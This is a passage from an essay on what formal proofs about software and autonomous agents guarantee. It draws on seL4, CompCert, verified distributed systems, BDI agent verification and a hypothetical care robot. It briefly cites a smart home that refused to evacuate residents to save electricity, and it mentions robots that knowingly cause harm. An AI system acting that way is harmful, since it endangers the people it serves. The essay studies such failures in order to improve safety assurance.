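| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM processors |
| The start-up code is correct | About 1,200 lines; the proof begins once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent state |
| The hardware works as its formal model predicts | Excludes tampering, faults and operation outside the permitted conditions |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Part of the assembly code |
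| The proof includes every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to be safe | People compiled the conditions, and the prover does not check that the set is complete |
| Devices that write directly to memory are absent or well behaved | Someone has to verify their drivers |
| The hardware model contains every channel through which secrets could leak | Applies only to the confidentiality proof, and known to be false |

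The last row is unusual because the developers publish an assumption they know to be false. They narrow the conclusion to account for it, which is better than reporting a strong conclusion that depends on a false condition. The proof shows that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model, which do not include timing.

In all three cases, the great majority of the faults were in what the proofs assumed. Programmers made wrong assumptions about networks, disks and processors, even though these come with manuals and behave much the same for every customer. Nobody can write a manual for what relatives mean when they say that a resident is asleep. A compiler also avoids one of the agent's problems, because its input is the source code itself rather than a report about something else that could be false.

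The evidence doesn't show that proof was the best use of the effort. Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, including ZooKeeper and Cassandra, and found 12 protocol bugs, the type that was absent from the verified prototypes. These made up about 2% of the 555 reports. (The categories in their table add up to 549, which hardly changes the share.) Most of the reports concerned storage and management tools, which the verified systems mostly lacked. On a mailing list about system safety, Derek Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that proof should be compared with other techniques given the same resources. His objection is fair, and Fonseca and colleagues themselves warn against comparing bug counts between prototypes and mature systems.

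### Knowing harm and mistaken harm

In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster ask whether a robot that knowingly causes danger is worse than one that causes the same danger by accident, a question that does not arise for compilers. They think the difference matters, not least to the public, and add that few safeguards can protect people from a "vindictive" robot. They want to ensure that any harm an agent causes comes from a mistaken view of its surroundings, in which case they call the agent "innocent".

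They express the principle as a formula:

**B**(φ → ◇bad) → ¬**I**φ

Here **I**φ means that the agent intends φ. If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends φ.

They also compare the agent with a pilot. When engineers argue that an aircraft is safe, they usually assume that a pilot with the right information and abilities will try to keep it safe, and they don't examine the pilot's intentions further. With a symbolic agent, engineers can examine the intentions directly. This is a gain because a proof replaces something that certifiers have to take on trust in people. The comparison is limited, though, because it assumes that the pilot has the right information.

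This formula, like the property that an agent never believes something bad is happening, is true of an agent with no beliefs on the matter. If the unmanned aircraft's planner returned its routes without labels, the agent could choose the one towards the staff member and still satisfy the formula.

Carelessness falls between knowing and mistaken harm, and the law has terms for it such as recklessness and negligence. Under the care robot's original plan, a relative's message could stop a call for help indefinitely, although a touch on the arm would have raised doubts. The proof classes that robot as misinformed, just as it would a robot that had made every possible check. Designers can make the proof cover some carelessness, because an agent's rules determine whether it seeks a second observation before a dangerous step. For example, they could require that the robot never gives up on an unresponsive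 resident unless it believes that it has checked twice. AJPF can check that property whatever the messages contain.

Fisher and colleagues separate two claims about a satellite that has to stay on a path. The first is that if the satellite leaves its path, it eventually recognises this. The second is that once it has recognised this, it intends to return. They do not try to prove that it never leaves the path, since no rule can prevent every disturbance. AJPF can prove the second claim, but the first is about the sensors and needs a separate analysis, which the article leaves to others. If the sensors fail, the satellite can drift away without violating the property that AJPF proved.

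The distinction also depends on being able to list the agent's beliefs. A Gwendolen agent stores them explicitly. A language model that chooses its own tool calls does not, so an engineer cannot prove in the same way that it never knowingly chose harm. Contracts on its tool calls restrict what it does but do not establish what it believed.

### How much a list of assumptions narrows the search

Many defenders of formal methods claim only that a proof reduces the number of places where a fault can be. Boyer and Moore's *Program Verification* defines the activity as using mathematical techniques to debug software and its specifications, a definition that includes no guarantee about the finished system. seL4's developers argue that an assumption is not a limitation, because to trust the kernel a reader has to examine a few small, specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code.

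Fonseca and colleagues explain why the proved part is so reliable. An ordinary program fails if a programmer makes one mistake. A verified component violates a proved property only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides the programmer's mistake. The unproved code around it lacks this protection, although it amounted to only a few hundred lines in the systems they studied.

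This is persuasive as long as the list is complete. The 11 bugs around the proved code came from expectations that the programmers had not checked, some of which had never been written down. Nobody had stated that memory would suffice for a list of 500,000 entries. The documentation for the library that Chapar used did not mention that part of a message stays behind after a failed send and can end up in the next message. A prover checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions in the model, but it can't detect anything the model leaves out. seL4's developers acknowledge this limit for memory accesses, where readers have to trust that the developers found every condition.

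The length of a list of assumptions is also a poor measure of the work that remains. An engineer can review 340 lines of assembly code in a reasonable time. The care robot's list might be shorter than any of seL4's, with a single entry that the resident is asleep whenever the robot believes `asleep(resident)`, but nobody has found a way to check that entry.

### Fetzer's objection

Some philosophers hold that proofs about programs do not establish what happens in the world. Fetzer's *Program verification* (1988), in *Communications of the ACM*, distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures that people can prove things about as in mathematics, from programs, which are causal models of those structures. A running program's behavior depends on a physical machine, and logic alone cannot settle how a machine will behave. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be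 a general and completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform. Brian Cantwell Smith had already argued in *The limits of correctness* (1985) that a proof of correctness does not extend to the world.

The article angered many computer scientists. A letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused Fetzer of wrongly treating an absolute guarantee as the goal of verification. Thirty years later, *Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019) offered a refutation a few lines long. It argued that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that some specifications are true of everything. Any program provably meets such a specification, so program verification is possible.

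Ladkin's argument defeats the claim that nobody can prove anything about a real program. But a specification that is true of everything asks nothing of the program, so this proof is no help to someone who wants to know how the program will perform. Fetzer's conclusion was about performance. The two positions are compatible once the proof is split in two:

- If the machine behaves as the model describes, the program does what the specification requires.
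- This machine behaves as the model describes.

Logic can establish the first statement. The second needs measurements and tests, and Fetzer is right that no proof replaces them. seL4's developers similarly write that some bottom layer of assumptions about the physical world always remains, and that their predictions fail if a cosmic ray changes the memory. They add that testing does not help against cosmic rays either, so the gap is not unique to proofs.

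A proof is therefore a guarantee only in combination with evidence for the second statement, and the strength of that evidence varies widely. CompCert's users can rely on six years of processor time spent on testing. The care robot has a second gap, which Fetzer's argument did not need, between the predicate in the machine's memory and the person in the bed, and that gap could remain even if the computer always worked perfectly.

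### Putting the world into the proof

In 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed a different answer for AI systems, called "guaranteed safe AI". Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. Critics doubt that models of the world can support such guarantees.

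Fisher and colleagues had argued a decade earlier that engineers can make a model of the world more precise but never perfect, so they can never say for certain what an action will do. This is one reason they prove things about the agent's choices instead. For the rescue robot, the program alone supported only conclusions about the robot's beliefs. Proving that the robot finds the human, which is what a rescue team wants, required three further assumptions that amount to a small model of the world.

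The history of verified software supports the critics to some extent. CompCert's processor model left out a limit, and seL4's hardware model leaves out timing. Both describe machines that people designed, whereas a model of a care home would have to cover relatives who guess, reassure or send a message an hour late.

A model can support a proof without being accurate, as long as it permits everything that actually happens. But engineers can prove fewer properties with such a permissive model. The obedient cruise-control agent, for example, passed only when the model excluded reckless drivers.

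For the care robot, a permissive model would allow the resident to be unconscious whatever the message says. The original plan fails against that model because the robot may never call for help. The revised plan, in which the robot touches the resident's arm and checks again, passes if the model also assumes that the robot never mistakes another sound for an answer. So engineers can use a rough model to reject a bad design before anyone is hurt, without knowing any error rates, as long as someone thought to include an unconscious resident. This seems a more realistic use of world models than guaranteeing safety in a home full of people. Where the surroundings are simple and engineers can measure them, as on a taxiway, a model can support stronger guarantees.

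The three-layer design of Bensalem and colleagues falls in between. Engineers describe the conditions in which they have certified the robot, such as layout, visibility, time of day, permissions and social norms, instead of modelling the whole home. Outside those conditions, no later guarantee holds. The operational layer checks the conditions, but its check is only as good as the robot's perception of them.

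### What different readers can learn

*The designer* learns where to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only the code around the proved code. It duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and produces spurious operating system errors, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The designer of the care robot could test the part that turns messages into predicates in the same way, by sending a message twice, delivering one late or combining two that contradict each other.

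The toolkit also tests specifications by breaking the program on purpose. If the damaged program still passes, the specification is too weak. On three IronFleet functions, a tool that made random changes needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to disable the filter for repeated requests in a way the verifier still accepted. This method would have revealed the gap in the ethical aircraft's four properties, which still hold if the agent prefers the emergency landing to the less harmful return to base. Designers should also occasionally give the verifier a false claim to check that it rejects it.

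Attempting a proof can reveal conflicts in an agent's behaviour or in the rules it must follow. When Fisher and colleagues tried and failed to verify the satellite agent, they found that a request arriving during a repair could make the satellite try to move to two places at once. They also checked an unmanned aircraft against two rules. One requires a right turn when another aircraft approaches head-on, and the other forbids right turns during navigation near an airfield unless the aircraft has been told otherwise. If another aircraft approaches head-on near the airfield, the agent can satisfy the formulas for both rules only by ceasing to believe that it is turning as part of navigation. The designer has to decide whether the rules are meant to allow that.

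*The accident investigator* learns in which order to look. Suppose a resident has a stroke in the night and the robot does not call for help. The investigator can work through the robot's log:

1. Compare the robot's actions with its beliefs. If its rules required a call and it made none, the fault is in the core, the verification tools or the computer. The proof makes this unlikely, but the crash in Verdi's verified code is a reason to check.
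2. Compare the beliefs with the facts. If the robot believed `asleep(resident)` while she was unconscious, the fault is in the input component.
3. If every belief was true and the robot followed its rules, the engineers proved the wrong property. That happened to the smart home that refused to evacuate its residents because switching on the lights used electricity.

The proof changes how likely each explanation of an accident is. Suppose that, without the proof, an investigator would blame the rules in 30% of such accidents, the inputs in 50% and the choice of property in 20%. If the proof rules out the first, the inputs rise to about 71% and the choice of property to about 29%. These numbers are only illustrative, and because they describe accidents that have already happened, they can't be used to predict how many will occur.

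The investigation then has to look beyond the proof. The daughter may have been mistaken, the language model may have misread her, or the message may have been out of date. The designer has to store the original message and the time at which the robot adopted the belief so that the investigator can find out which happened. Even if the core acted correctly, that doesn't settle who is responsible, because somebody decided that a text message could cancel a call for help.

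The regulator and the user mostly want to know how often people will be harmed, and a proof alone is not enough to work that out. The bound P(not G) ≤ P(not A) gives a figure only if someone can estimate how often the assumption fails. Suppose false inputs lead to harm in 10 of every million decisions, and errors in the rules lead to harm in 1. A proof that eliminates the errors in the rules lowers the total from 11 to 10. If nobody knows how often false inputs lead to harm, the regulator knows that one cause of harm is gone but not how much harm remains.

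The proof is still useful to a regulator because it determines which rates have to be measured. The care robot's original plan depends on an error rate that would take years to measure, while the revised plan depends on one that the home can test with volunteers. A regulator could reasonably refuse the first design and accept the second, even though AJPF can prove that each follows its own rules.

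Users can sometimes make an assumption true. seL4's proof that one program cannot alter another's data holds only if whoever sets up the system has not given the first permission to write to the second. The project supplies a verified program that sets up the permissions from a description. A care home has no similar way to control what families write, but it can at least tell the daughter that "just sleeping" may delay help, and ask her to write it only if she has just tried to wake her mother.

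### How people hear the word "verified"

A blog post about Fonseca and colleagues' paper, with the same title, *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems* (2017), opens with a short joke. Someone asks a developer whether a distributed system is free of bugs. The developer answers that it is formally verified, and the first person repeats the question. A joke is not evidence of how most people understand the word, but it is easy to find cases in which the word covers less than a listener might suppose:

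- seL4 has verified and unverified configurations, and developers have found defects in mature unverified ones, such as the version for several processor cores. A product that "runs on seL4" may use either.
- Bensalem and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that achieved perfect conformance with its rules about the order of an agent's actions on two customer-service benchmarks. They point out that it does not address whether the agent's surroundings are as the rules suppose.
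- IronFleet's tool reported that files were verified when the prover had not run.

The first two descriptions are accurate, and a specialist would ask the right follow-up question. A care manager who reads "verified" in a brochure probably would not. If the manager cancels the two-hourly visits as a result, a false `asleep(resident)` that a nurse would have caught by midnight can last until morning. The proof has not changed, but people's interpretation of it has made a failed assumption more likely to cause harm.

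Developers can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by saying exactly what they have verified. "The robot's emergency response is verified" is easy to misread. A clearer statement would be: "We have proved that the robot calls for help if the resident does not respond and it does not believe that she is asleep. It may believe she is asleep because a relative said so. We do not know how often the relative is wrong." Few companies would print the last sentence in a brochure, so a regulator may have to require it.
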